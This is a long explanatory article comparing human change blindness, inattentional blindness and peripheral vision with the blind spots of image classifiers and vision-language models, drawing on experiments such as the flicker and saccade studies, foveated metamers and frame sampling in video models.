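# Change Blindness, Inattentional Blindness and the Blind Spots of Machine Vision

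## What counts as a blind spot, in people and in machines

In the broad sense that fits both people and machines, a blind spot is something in a scene that an observer fails to use or report. The term also refers to the small patch of each retina that has no receptors, which is a separate subject. According to Rensink (2009, *Attention*), psychologists began studying such failures in the mid-1950s by testing whether people notice that a dot in an array has moved. Programs that interpret images also have blind spots, some of which look very unlike ours.

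A pedestrian giving directions to a stranger may keep talking after a different person has taken the stranger's place. An image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one category on a fixed list, may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixel values differ by amounts too small for people to notice. These errors are opposites, because the pedestrian misses a large change and the classifier responds to a tiny one.

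Let f(x) be an observer's response to a view x. The pedestrian's error is that f(x) = f(x′) when the difference between x and x′ matters, while the classifier's error is that f(x) ≠ f(x′) when the difference doesn't matter. In both cases, people judge which differences matter. Anyone who sees the two strangers side by side can tell them apart, and anyone who sees the two photographs would give them the same label.

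Invariance means giving the same response to different inputs. Engineers want a good deal of it, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the frame, and it does harm only when the ignored difference matters. An observer that ignored every difference would never be fooled by a faint pattern in the pixels, but it would also never notice that one stranger had been swapped for another, so reducing one error can make the other worse. Machines make both errors, and the large differences they miss are often ones that no person would miss.

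### Change blindness and inattentional blindness

People fail to notice large things in two main ways. Change blindness is the failure to notice an obvious change between an earlier and a later view. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected item, typically while busy with another task. *Change blindness and inattentional blindness* (Jensen, Yao and colleagues, 2011) defines them similarly. The missed thing must be easy to see once somebody points it out, which excludes anything the eye cannot register. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* gives an example of such an excluded case, a compression artefact in an image that stays invisible even to a viewer who knows where to look.

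In inattentional blindness, the observer misses the presence of something, while in change blindness, the observer misses a transition from one state to another. Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, calls presence first-order information and transitions second-order information. Suppose that two pictures alternate on a screen, each visible half of the time. Speeding up the alternation increases the number of transitions, but each picture is still present for the same share of the time.

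Perceiving a change takes more steps than seeing that a gorilla is standing in a room, which requires no stored earlier view and no comparison. To perceive a change, the observer has to load the earlier view into visual short-term memory, hold it there, compare it with the later view and, if they match, clear the memory and move on to another part of the scene. A failure at any step produces change blindness.

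Inattentional blindness and change blindness also respond differently to warnings. Rensink points to experiments by the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, in which inattentional blindness vanished once observers suspected a test of the extra item was coming. Change blindness is worse when the change is unexpected, but it persists in people who know a change will occur, and even in people who have practised looking for one. Rensink tentatively suggests that seeing an object takes only diffuse attention, spread over a wide area, while seeing a change takes attention focused on the thing that changes.

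Spotting a difference between two pictures shown side by side is a different task from seeing one thing change over time, and Rensink warns that the two may rely on different mechanisms. A test that gives a program both pictures at once measures how well it detects differences, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of change blindness experiments.

### How the eye samples a scene

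People see sharply only with the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina that covers one or two degrees of visual angle, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. They see less detail as eccentricity, the distance in degrees from the centre of gaze, increases. To compensate, they move their eyes about three times a second, in fast jumps called saccades separated by pauses called fixations. A sudden change normally produces a transient, a local flicker or motion that draws attention to the spot. During a saccade, the image smears across the retina and the visual system suppresses much of the signal, which can hide the transient and therefore the change. A blink, a blank screen or an object passing in front can also hide the transient.

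### From pixels to an answer

Machines also sample scenes, by rules that their designers fix in advance. An image classifier usually starts by shrinking the picture to a standard square, often 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves a 12-megapixel photograph with about one pixel for every 240 it had. The classifier's learned layers then turn the remaining values into one score for each category on a fixed list. The scores are rescaled into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability becomes the label. An ordinary classifier gives the whole picture one label, however many things it contains, and has no output for "none of these".

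A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a connector between the two. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and then mixes information between patches over several layers of computation. The connector converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors in the format the language model uses for pieces of words. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the connector compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Each token then covers 32 × 32 pixels, according to *CueClash* (2026), a study of how VLMs judge depth. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot becomes about 2,000 tokens, and one token may have to represent several letters of small print.

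The language model receives the visual tokens, usually followed by the user's question, and writes its answer by repeatedly computing a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, selecting one and appending it to the sequence. It draws on the image through attention, a weighted lookup. Each visual token j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The text being processed is used to compute a query q, and the lookup returns the sum of the values, each weighted in proportion to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of dimensions in the key. A patch whose key matches the query poorly adds almost nothing to that lookup, even though its token is in the model's input.

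Each token can draw only on earlier tokens. When the picture comes before the question, the picture's stored keys and values are therefore the same whatever the question is, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*.

Most current video models are VLMs that receive a selection of frames. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how well such models locate events in time, sampled one frame a second in one set-up and capped the number of tokens for the whole video. With a cap of 14,336 tokens, each frame of a 110-second clip could be at most about 320 × 320 pixels. At that sampling rate and cap, longer videos have coarser frames. Other models keep the frame size fixed and save tokens by dropping frames.

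Some models also merge neighbouring frames. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) examined models that feed two frames into each patch, applying learned weights W₀ to the earlier frame (f₁) and W₁ to the later one (f₂). In Qwen3-VL the two sets of weights are nearly identical, so W₀f₁ + W₁f₂ is close to W(f₁ + f₂), and the patch in effect adds the frames together. Swapping the two frames would leave the token almost unchanged, so the tokens preserve the order of successive pairs but little of the order within each pair.

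An agent that works from screenshots runs a VLM in a loop. Software captures the screen, often shrinks the capture, and passes it to the model with the user's instructions and some record of earlier steps. The model outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the software performs it and captures the screen again. The screen can change between the last capture and the moment the action takes effect, a period called the observation-to-action gap. Still captures also carry no transient, so unless the software flags what is new, the agent can find a change only by comparing the latest capture with an earlier one, if its input still contains one.

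### Four places where a failure can occur

People and machine vision systems can fail to report something correctly in four ways: they never sample it, they receive it but don't use or compare it, they use it but leave it out of the report because of the task, or they misread it.

No later stage of processing can recover what the observer never sampled, though it may guess correctly. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, count changes that coincide with a saccade as a possible case of complete failure to see, whether consciously or unconsciously. Machines lose information by shrinking images and by leaving gaps between frames or screenshots. If a system takes one frame every T seconds, an event lasting d seconds, where d is less than T, has a d/T chance of appearing in a frame. At one frame a second, a gesture lasting a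 fifth of a second is missed four times in five.

People can also take in information and then not use it. Change blindness does not prove that people store almost nothing of what they see, as Simons and Rensink (2005) explain in *Change blindness*. The earlier view might fade or be overwritten before it is compared with the new one, sit in a pathway that the comparison cannot reach, be in the wrong format for comparison, or be available but never compared. They held that no study had ruled out all four possibilities. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn*, a paper on learning from screen recordings, gives the example of a viewer of a spreadsheet lesson who misses an icon changing colour but may still remember a lot about the icons.

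Researchers can look inside a machine. Liu and colleagues trained simple probes on, or matched patterns in, the stored visual values of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and found enough information to outline objects and match points between images. For a third of the art-style questions in one benchmark, the right information was present in the language model but did not reach the answer. *CueClash* notes, however, that a successful probe shows only that a quantity is available in the model's internal numbers, not that the model uses it. Researchers can also test whether a model needs an image by removing it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that blurred the images in twelve question-answering benchmarks step by step. Many of the answers from three models survived even when nothing of the image remained,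 so those answers cannot have needed it.

Identifying omissions caused by the task requires a different comparison. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gives a model the same input under two instructions, an open one that asks for everything important and a narrow one that sets a specific job. Let R be 1 if the answer mentions a given hazard and 0 if it does not. The gap for that item is R(open) − R(narrow), and Shin counts only items where R(open) = 1. Without that restriction, a hazard that the model could never have reported would be mistaken for one that the instruction suppressed.

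In studies of inattentional blindness, Nartker and colleagues found that observers who denied noticing anything unusual still did better than chance when choosing whether the unexpected object had been on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue. The failure to report the object therefore seems to come partly from how much evidence people want before they say yes, and partly from weaker perception.

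In a misreading, the information arrives and affects the answer, but the answer is wrong. The mislabelled photograph is an example. Nartker and colleagues discuss a theory that people experience the most likely scene consistent with a rough summary of what the eye takes in. If so, people may misread in a related way when they miss an unlikely object, such as a motorcycle between lanes.

It is seldom possible to tell from a wrong answer where the error arose. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models, mostly from 2025, on whether a vehicle changed lanes. They scored between 14% and 31% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while people scored 100%. The models' usual mistake was to say that the vehicle had kept to its lane. They may have misread the motion, or they may have habitually given the most common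 answer without using the motion at all. The remedy depends on where the error arose. More frames help only if the missing thing was never sampled, and a broader instruction helps only if the model would report the thing when asked.

### Exploitable blind spots, and failures that only look alike

A blind spot is exploitable when another party can deliberately and reliably trigger it by choosing the input or its timing. Many failures are not exploitable. For example, a driver may overlook a motorcycle that nobody placed there, and nobody can count on the next driver overlooking it too.

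The more tries someone has at exploiting a blind spot, the less reliable the failure has to be. A conjuror gets one performance per audience, but someone attacking a classifier can test thousands of altered pictures on a copy of it and submit only the one that works. The same model also tends to run in many places, so an input that fools it once will often fool it elsewhere. People vary more, and they learn. Rensink notes that in experiments on inattentional blindness, the effect is usually much weaker after the trial in which the unexpected object first appears. Change blindness is more durable, since a warning does little to remove it, but anyone exploiting it still has to hide the moment of the change.

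People and models can fail on the same scene for different reasons. Shin calls the omissions in models a behavioural analogue of inattentional blindness, but argues that the mechanism probably differs because transformers, the type of network behind VLMs, do not share the human limit on attention. The order of processing gives some independent support for this. Telling people to count basketball passes directs their eyes and attention while they watch, which can change how much of the scene they process. When a VLM receives the picture before the question, the question cannot change the stored visual tokens, only what the model retrieves from them and what it writes.

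The argument is weaker if the instruction comes before the image. Liu and colleagues found that placing text ahead of the image improved the visual representations on three tasks, so an early instruction does affect how the model processes the picture. Even then, people and models differ after they answer. A person questioned at the end of a video can rely only on memory, while a model whose input still contains the image can refer back to the same image tokens.

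## Sharp vision at the centre of gaze and coarse vision around it

The eye samples a scene unevenly, so people lose much of the detail before attention or memory is involved. By contrast, software that shrinks a photograph for an image classifier reduces every part of it by the same factor.

### How detail falls off with eccentricity

The unevenness begins in the retina. Cones, the receptors for daylight and colour vision, are densest in the fovea. Their density falls to less than a tenth of that peak within a few tens of degrees, according to the review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026). Retinal ganglion cells, which pool the receptors' signals, thin out in a similar way. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process the image, devotes far more of its surface to the centre of gaze than to an equal area of the periphery, a pattern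 called cortical magnification.

To test how much cortical magnification explains, researchers can enlarge patterns in the periphery until they cover as much cortex as smaller patterns near the centre. *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity* reports an experiment in which this adjustment removed the difference in how faint a pattern people could detect at 2° and 6° from the centre of gaze. Sensitivity still differed between directions at the same distance, such as above and beside the centre of gaze.

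The smallest detail that a person can resolve grows roughly linearly with eccentricity:

s(E) = s₀(1 + E/E₂)

Here s₀ is the smallest resolvable size at the centre of gaze, E is the eccentricity, and E₂ is the eccentricity at which that size has doubled.

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) give recent values for these constants in *Resolution limit of the eye*. They mounted a 4K monitor on rails and moved it towards or away from the observer, which changed the number of pixels per degree of visual angle without resampling the picture. Observers viewed two intervals and had to choose the one that contained a fine striped pattern. For 18 observers, the limit at the centre of gaze was 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white stripes, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. Display makers have often treated 60 pixels per degree, which corresponds to "20/20" vision on an optician's chart, as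 the limit of the eye. Most of the observers were students or members of the laboratory, with a mean age of about 25, so older people would probably score lower.

At the limit of 94 pixels per degree, a pixel is 0.64 minutes of arc wide (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), which gives s₀. The black-and-white limit fell by a factor of 2.3 between the centre of gaze and 10°. Setting 1 + 10/E₂ = 2.3 gives E₂ ≈ 7.7°, and the formula then yields these values:

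| Eccentricity | 1 + E/E₂ | Smallest resolvable pixel | Pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.64 minutes of arc | 94 |
| 10° | 2.3 | 1.5 minutes of arc | 41 |
| 30° | 4.9 | 3.1 minutes of arc | 19 |

Ashraf and colleagues tested nothing beyond 20°, so the value at 30° is an extrapolation. It is probably a little high, because at 20° the formula gives 26 pixels per degree, while their estimate for the median observer is 22. People also vary a good deal, and the 95th percentile at 20° was 35 pixels per degree.

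The constants depend on the observer's task. For red-green and yellow-violet stripes, the limit dropped almost fivefold by 10°, which corresponds to an E₂ of only about 2.6°. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, a paper on visual search, cites measurements by the psychologist Stuart Anstis in which people could identify a single letter 0.2° tall at an eccentricity of 5° but needed one 1.3° tall at 30°. The required height therefore rose 6.5-fold, whereas the formula with an E₂ of 7.7° predicts a threefold rise.

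According to *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, textbook illustrations that heavily blur the periphery are misleading, because resolution falls only moderately. At 40 centimetres, a capital letter in 10-point print is about 0.28° tall, which by Anstis's measurements is large enough to read 5° from the centre of gaze. Yet people cannot read a line of such print while looking 5° away from it.

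### Crowding

The reason is crowding, the difficulty of identifying an object in peripheral vision when other objects are close to it. A letter that people can read by itself becomes unreadable when other letters flank it, though they can still see that letters are there. Anyone can check this by looking steadily at one word on a page and trying to read the words a few lines below.

Under Bouma's law, a rule of thumb named after the researcher Herman Bouma, the zone of interference extends to about half the eccentricity. For a letter 5° from the centre of gaze, neighbours within about 2.5° interfere, a distance roughly nine times the height of the letter in the example above. Because the zone depends on eccentricity, not letter size, larger letters help only if the spacing grows too.

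One influential explanation is that the visual system combines features over a region that grows with eccentricity. When a letter and its neighbours fall within the same region, the system mixes their strokes, and the observer sees something like a texture of letter parts. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that fixed regions cannot be the whole explanation. Objects well outside Bouma's zone can change how strongly the near neighbours interfere with the target. In another experiment, turning just the two line segments nearest the target substantially reduced crowding, although Bouma's law predicted that a much larger area would have to change. Both results suggest that how the visual system groups objects affects which features it mixes.

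### Summary statistics and human metamers

The psychologist Ruth Rosenholtz has developed the idea of combined features into a general account of peripheral vision. She proposes that the visual system describes each peripheral region by summary statistics, such as the average orientation of its edges and how often different features occur together, and discards the exact arrangement. Rosenholtz and colleagues tested this by showing people images that preserved only these statistics. Performance when people looked straight at these images correlated with performance on other tasks in which the original images were in the periphery.

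Metamers, physically different images that an observer cannot tell apart, offer a stricter test. In the classic example from colour vision, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to yellow light of a single wavelength. If peripheral vision kept only summary statistics, two images with the same statistics in every region should also look identical.

Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli built such images in 2011. They covered a photograph with overlapping regions, each with a diameter equal to a scale s times its eccentricity, and calculated texture statistics within each region. They then adjusted the pixels of new images until the statistics in every region matched those of the photograph. A larger s allows more of the arrangement to change. They found that the critical scale, the largest s at which people still cannot tell the images apart, was about 0.5. That matched both Bouma's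 law and the size of receptive fields (the areas of the visual field to which single neurons respond) in V2, the next visual area after V1. Many researchers took this as a link between crowding, a particular brain area and what people experience.

However, Wallis and colleagues point out that Freeman and Simoncelli's observers only compared synthetic images with each other. Two patches of white noise with the same average brightness and contrast as a street scene would be hard to tell apart, but easy to distinguish from the scene itself. If the regions are the same for every picture, the model must also produce metamers for every picture, so the photograph with the smallest critical scale sets the limit for the whole visual system.

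Wallis and colleagues therefore had eight people pick the odd one out of three images. Some trials compared a real photograph with synthetic versions of it. At a scale of 0.5, all eight people could tell the difference. The critical scale averaged 0.36 for photographs dominated by textures such as grass or gravel, but 0.22 for scenes with buildings, faces or text. In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled a circular patch centred 6° from the centre of gaze. People rarely noticed even a patch with a radius of nearly 5° when it lay in a textured area, but they easily detected much smaller ones in areas with distinct objects and edges.

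Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, applied the method to simpler statistics, using images that covered about 54° by 42°. One model matched only the average brightness of each region. Another also matched contrast energy, the amount of contrast at each orientation and level of detail.

| Statistics matched | Images compared | Critical scale | Region diameter at 10° | Source |
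|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Two synthetic images | 0.5 | 5° | Freeman and Simoncelli |
| Texture | Photograph and synthetic image, textures | 0.36 | 3.6° | Wallis and colleagues |
| Texture | Photograph and synthetic image, scenes | 0.22 | 2.2° | Wallis and colleagues |
| Contrast energy | Two synthetic images | 0.25 | 2.5° | Broderick and colleagues |
| Contrast energy | Photograph and synthetic image | 0.065 | 0.65° | Broderick and colleagues |
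| Brightness | Photograph and synthetic image | 0.017 | 0.17° | Broderick and colleagues |

Broderick and colleagues attribute the gap between the two types of comparison partly to starting the synthetic images from white noise, which makes them resemble one another more than they resemble the photograph. When one participant, an author, compared synthetic images that had started from other photographs, the critical scale for contrast energy was 0.11 instead of 0.25. The study had only eight participants and did not track their eyes, though each image appeared for only a fifth of a second, which left little time to look around.

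The original match between 0.5 and Bouma's law is therefore weak evidence about how peripheral scenes look to people. Summary statistics still predict well which peripheral tasks people find hard, but the texture model fails to explain appearance at the 0.5 scale. Wallis and colleagues suspect that a better model would have to separate objects from their surroundings before pooling. Researchers can also generate metamers for artificial networks by matching a network's internal responses instead of summary statistics.

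### Removing colour outside the centre of gaze

A gaze-contingent display tracks the viewer's eyes and changes the picture depending on where they look. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) used one to test how much colour people notice in the periphery. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and explored filmed 360° scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, with no other task.

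After four ordinary trials of 20 seconds each, a critical trial began with seven seconds in full colour. Over the next five seconds, the software gradually removed the colour from everything beyond a set distance from the centre of gaze, and the surroundings stayed grey for the last eight seconds. The coloured area followed the eyes, fading from full colour at 4° to grey at its outer limit. Each of the four groups of 40 people had a different limit: 10°, 17.5°, 25° or 32.5°.

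The experimenter then asked four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colours had looked different. Cohen and colleagues counted people as unaware only if they answered no to all four and, when shown the effect, confirmed that they had missed it. By this measure, 30% of the 10° group missed the change, as did 50% at 17.5°, 65% at 25° and 83% at 32.5°. A circle with a radius of 10° covers less than 5% of the visual field.

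Everyone could see the grey surroundings once the experimenter pointed them out, so a shortage of cones cannot explain the result. In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the effect pressed a button whenever they saw colour disappear. They detected it half the time when the grey began about 37.5° from the centre of gaze. The headset's picture extended to about 45°.

Peripheral colour still has some effect. Even in the 10° group, 70% of people showed some awareness of the change. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* reviews experiments in which people searched scenes more slowly, less accurately and with shorter eye movements after researchers removed the colour. Peripheral colour seems to help people choose where to look next, whether or not they would notice its absence.

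Familiarity may affect what people notice, but the evidence is thin. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that 33% of people noticed the missing colour after seeing a neighbouring view of a scene they had studied, while none did after a blank grey image. Each group had only six people, so the 33% is two people. If two of the twelve were going to notice anyway, both would land in the first group by chance almost a quarter of the time.

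Engineers use the same principle to save computation in headsets, through a technique called foveated rendering. A display that covers a circle with a radius of 50° and must look perfectly sharp needs about 69 million pixels at a uniform 94 pixels per degree. If the resolution falls with eccentricity according to the formula above, it needs about 4 million, though this estimate applies the formula well beyond the range that Ashraf and colleagues tested.

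The savings depend on correctly estimating how much detail the eye can resolve away from the centre of gaze. *Foveated near-eye display for mixed reality using liquid crystal photonics* describes a display that surrounds a sharp central image 15° across with a coarser one, assuming that the eye can resolve only about 10 pixels per degree at 7.5° from the centre of gaze. The measurements by Ashraf and colleagues imply nearly 50 pixels per degree for high-contrast patterns, so some viewers would probably see the coarseness. The technique also works for only one viewer at a time, because the sharp image has to be where that person is looking, and an onlooker could look straight at the coarse part.

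### Is the impression of a detailed scene an illusion?

Most people feel that they see a whole scene in colour and detail at once. Beatson and colleagues point out that people cannot be building this picture by looking at each part in turn, because they look directly at very little of the scene. Someone making a peanut butter sandwich looks directly at almost nothing except the jar, the knife, the bread and their own hands.

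The psychologist Kevin O'Regan argued that people don't need a complete internal picture, because the world serves as an outside memory. Someone who wants to know the colour of a book on a shelf looks at it, and the answer comes so quickly that they seem to have known it all along. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and argued that people confuse information they could easily get with information they already have. On his view, people mistakenly believe they have a rich experience, and only that belief needs explaining. Both positions fit people's failure to notice changes made during saccades or the loss of colour from most of a scene.

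In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) argues that such failures make vision look poorer than it is. She holds that peripheral encoding preserves a great deal of useful information, but that many of the tasks researchers use to probe experience depend on the information it loses. She adds that other tasks require complicated decisions and would be hard even with a good view. Studies cited in *Face or building superiority in peripheral vision reversed by task requirements* found that people could tell whether a photograph contained an animal at better than chance even 70° from the centre of gaze, but could sort objects into edible and inedible only out to 30°.

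Two experiments count against a general bias towards overconfidence in peripheral vision, which could have explained the sense of richness. In one, which matched the difficulty of central and peripheral judgements, people were more confident in their central judgements of orientation. In the other, which asked them to recognise beaches, forests and other scenes, they were more confident in the periphery. A different experiment seemed to show overconfidence, because people were more confident in their wrong judgements of a peripheral target's orientation when flanking patterns crowded it. Beatson and colleagues object that this experiment never compared peripheral with central vision. The two comparisons are still only indirect evidence about the sense of richness, since confidence in one judgement is different from feeling that a whole scene is detailed.

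Beatson and colleagues think the visual system also fills in some of the missing detail. In the uniformity illusion, people who stare at the centre of a display gradually see the surrounding pattern change to match it. This filling-in could make neighbouring objects look alike, but in experiments on brightness, the centre influenced the periphery only when both belonged to the same object.

Part of the disagreement is about what people believe when a scene looks detailed to them. Measurements of acuity and crowding show that they are wrong if they believe they see every part of it sharply at once, but they are right if they believe that the scene is full of detail and that they can get any of it with a glance. O'Regan and Rosenholtz could both accept that the second belief is right.

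The colour-removal study counts against the view that summaries justify the impression, because a summary of a region should preserve its average colour. If people's experience rested on such summaries, they should have noticed when most of the scene turned grey. One possible reply is that using the summaries takes effort or attention, and *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence against the idea that people get them "cost-free". Another is that people saw the grey surroundings but forgot them before the questions began. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method cannot rule this out, but they doubt that anyone would notice the colour vanishing from over 95% of the visual world and then immediately forget it.

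## Changes hidden by eye movements, blinks and flicker

The usual explanation for change blindness is that an interruption, such as a blink, hides the transient, the brief visual signal that would otherwise draw attention to the change. Coarse peripheral vision can't fully explain change blindness, because people also miss changes that cover several degrees of the visual field, yet see them at once when someone points them out.

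A saccade, a blink, a blank screen or a film cut hides a change by producing transients all over the image at once, so the one at the changed item no longer stands out. The observer has to search instead, holding a few items from the earlier view in memory and checking them against the later one. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark proposed this account in *To See or Not to See* (1997), adding that new input overwrites whatever the observer was not attending to, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

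Saccades and blinks are common but short. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000) state in *Picture Changes During Blinks* that a saccade lasts 20 to 70 milliseconds and a blink 100 to 200 milliseconds, and that people blink 20 to 30 times a minute. At three saccades a second, saccades take up between 6% and 21% of viewing time, and blinks between 3% and 10%. Most sudden changes in daily life therefore happen during a fixation, when the transient is visible. In the laboratory, researchers time the change to coincide with the interruption.

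### Changing photographs during saccades

The review *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) describes an early experiment in which people read lines of text that alternated between capital and small letters. During some saccades, the computer switched the case of every letter. Readers almost never noticed, although the shape of every word had changed.

John Grimes did something similar with photographs in a study published in 1996. As Simons (2000) describes it, people studied the pictures for a later memory test while a computer altered details during their saccades. The experimenters had told them that the pictures might change and asked them to report any changes they noticed. According to Simons and Levin, the participants missed nearly 70% of the changes. They failed to notice when two men exchanged hats of different colours, and only half of them noticed when two people exchanged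 heads.

For about 25 years, nobody replicated the experiment. Then a 2022 conference abstract by Odegaard, Lee and colleagues, *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades*, described a replication at the University of Florida and Lingnan University in Hong Kong. At each site, 21 people viewed 100 new images, half of which changed during a saccade. Their main task was to remember as many details as possible, but they also had to report any change. The fuller account of the project, *Change detection and saccades*, reports that people missed about half the changes.

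This is lower than Grimes's figure, but the images were different, and the miss rate depends heavily on the material. Odegaard and colleagues found that it varied with the size of the altered area, the length of the saccade, when during the saccade the image changed, and how far the change was from the centre of gaze. In a second experiment, people more often noticed changes that altered the meaning of a scene or left an object out of place.

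The replication also examined what people were aware of when they missed a change. Overall, they were about equally likely to choose the old and the new version of the altered feature, as they would be if they were guessing. But people who had not looked at the item after it changed tended to choose the old version, while those who had looked at it tended to choose the new one. Guesses would not vary with gaze in this way, so some people who missed the change seem to have kept the old version in mind, perhaps because they never got a sharp view of the new one.

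Looking back at the changed item also helped people detect the change. *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades* describes earlier experiments with the same result, in which objects disappeared or rotated during a saccade. People sometimes missed a change until their eyes returned to the spot, so they must have stored something about the earlier view. Simons and Rensink caution that people may infer such a change from long-term memory, without having seen it happen.

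*The Blanking Effect on Detecting Changes in Natural Scenes across Saccades* reports that, in several studies, people detected changes across saccades much better if a blank appeared just after the eye landed. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that interruptions simply hide changes. One interpretation is that the visual system assumes the world stays still during a saccade, and consults its memory of the previous view only when it gets strong evidence against that assumption. If so, information about the previous view survives the saccade, and people miss the change partly because the visual system doesn't use that information.

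### The flicker experiments

A saccade might hide a change because of something specific to eye movements, or because it masks the transient. To separate these possibilities, Rensink and colleagues made changes in a flickering display that people could watch with their eyes still. A photograph appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. This pair appeared twice, then an altered version of the photograph appeared twice with the same timing and blanks, so the picture changed every 640 milliseconds. The cycle repeated until the observer pressed a key or a minute had passed.

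The 48 photographs were 27° wide and 18° high. In each, an object or area appeared and disappeared, changed colour or moved. Five other people had described every scene beforehand. Items that at least three of them mentioned counted as central, and items that none mentioned counted as marginal. Ten observers took part in each experiment. They knew what kinds of change to expect, and a response counted only if it described the change correctly.

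| Display | Average alternations needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks, marginal item changes | 17.1 | 10.9 seconds |
| Blanks, central item changes | 7.3 | 4.7 seconds |
| No blanks | 1.4 | 0.9 seconds |

Marginal changes took longer to find than central ones, even though they were on average about a fifth larger. In one picture, observers needed 10.4 seconds to notice that a railing behind some people had moved by 3°. In another, they needed 2.6 seconds to notice that a helicopter had moved by about the same distance. A few changes took more than 50 seconds to find.

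Rensink and colleagues then tested other explanations. Naming the changing item before the trial made search much faster, so poor visibility could not be the cause. When the name was always right, observers found marginal changes about as quickly as central ones. Removing the blanks between identical pictures, so that each version stayed on the screen for 560 milliseconds, made no significant difference, which suggested that people did not simply need longer to memorise each picture. In a follow-up, *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 2000), giving observers eight seconds to study the original picture before the flicker began did not help either. Blanks of 40, 160 and 320 milliseconds all left detection poor.

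Their argument for overwriting rests on iconic memory, a trace of the whole image that lasts about 300 milliseconds, much longer than the 80-millisecond blank. If the trace of the old picture had remained after the new one appeared, an object that moved should have looked doubled, and observers could have searched for doubled objects. Observers had difficulty finding such shifts, which suggests that the new picture replaces the trace. But we can infer little from this about more durable kinds of memory, and the results from saccades suggest that people do keep some details of what they have looked at.

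### Blinks, splashes and film cuts

O'Regan and colleagues used the same 48 pictures but made the change whenever the observer blinked. Ten students searched for changes while a tracker recorded their eyes. Only two noticed any connection between the changes and their blinks. The students usually detected a central change at the first blink. They usually missed a marginal change until the computer made it without a blink, which it did after 15 blinks or 48 seconds.

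When observers were looking within 1° of the change as it happened, they still missed it more than 40% of the time. When they were looking 2° to 10° away, they missed it about 90% of the time. The estimates come from ten people, and the researchers discarded 64 of 480 trials, mostly because of problems detecting blinks. Even so, looking at the right place clearly doesn't guarantee noticing a change there.

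A blink or a blank screen covers the changing item itself, so it might interfere with how the observer processes that item. To rule this out, researchers developed "mudsplash" displays, in which small patches flash elsewhere on the picture at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. In the 2000 follow-up, Rensink and colleagues flashed six checked rectangles, each 2° by 2.5°, for 80 milliseconds, with none of them covering the change. Simons and Levin report that mudsplashes cause somewhat weaker change blindness than blank screens, but that finding the change still takes considerable time and effort. The transient at the changing item remains visible in these displays but competes with the splashes.

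Film cuts also replace the whole image at once. Simons and Levin mention a scene in *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls* in which the pieces on a chessboard disappear between one shot and the next. Editors have long relied on audiences missing such errors. The director Edward Dmytryk thought a viewer watching an actor's eyes would overlook a mismatched arm or hand nine times out of ten, though this was his professional impression, not a measurement.

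### Changes too slow to notice

People also miss changes that happen too slowly to produce a transient, even without an interruption, as expected if they rely on transients to notice change. Simons and Rensink describe a photograph in which a building fades away over 12 seconds. Many observers see nothing happen, but realise that the building had gone when the original picture returns.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, studied what people remember when they miss a gradual change. They showed each online participant a 20-second video of a scene in which a large central area gradually changed colour over 16 seconds. The video also contained three quick, easily noticed changes, so that nobody would assume the scene was static. A mask then covered the area while a recorded word named it. When the area reappeared, participants had to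 say whether its colour matched the one they had seen just before the mask.

Frey and colleagues used two kinds of mask to examine two kinds of memory. A plain grey mask leaves the most recent visual trace largely intact, while a colourful cartoon disrupts it and leaves only sturdier memories. They concluded that people who missed the change had a precise but fragile memory of the latest colours, and a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to tell the stages of the change apart. Comparing the two memories would therefore have revealed little. With sudden changes, by contrast, people sometimes remember both views well enough but fail to compare them.

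Each participant had only one critical trial, so the results show the pattern across the group but not what any individual remembered. Participants watched at home without eye tracking, but the area covered the centre of the scene, so they could hardly have avoided looking at it.

### The store in which views are compared

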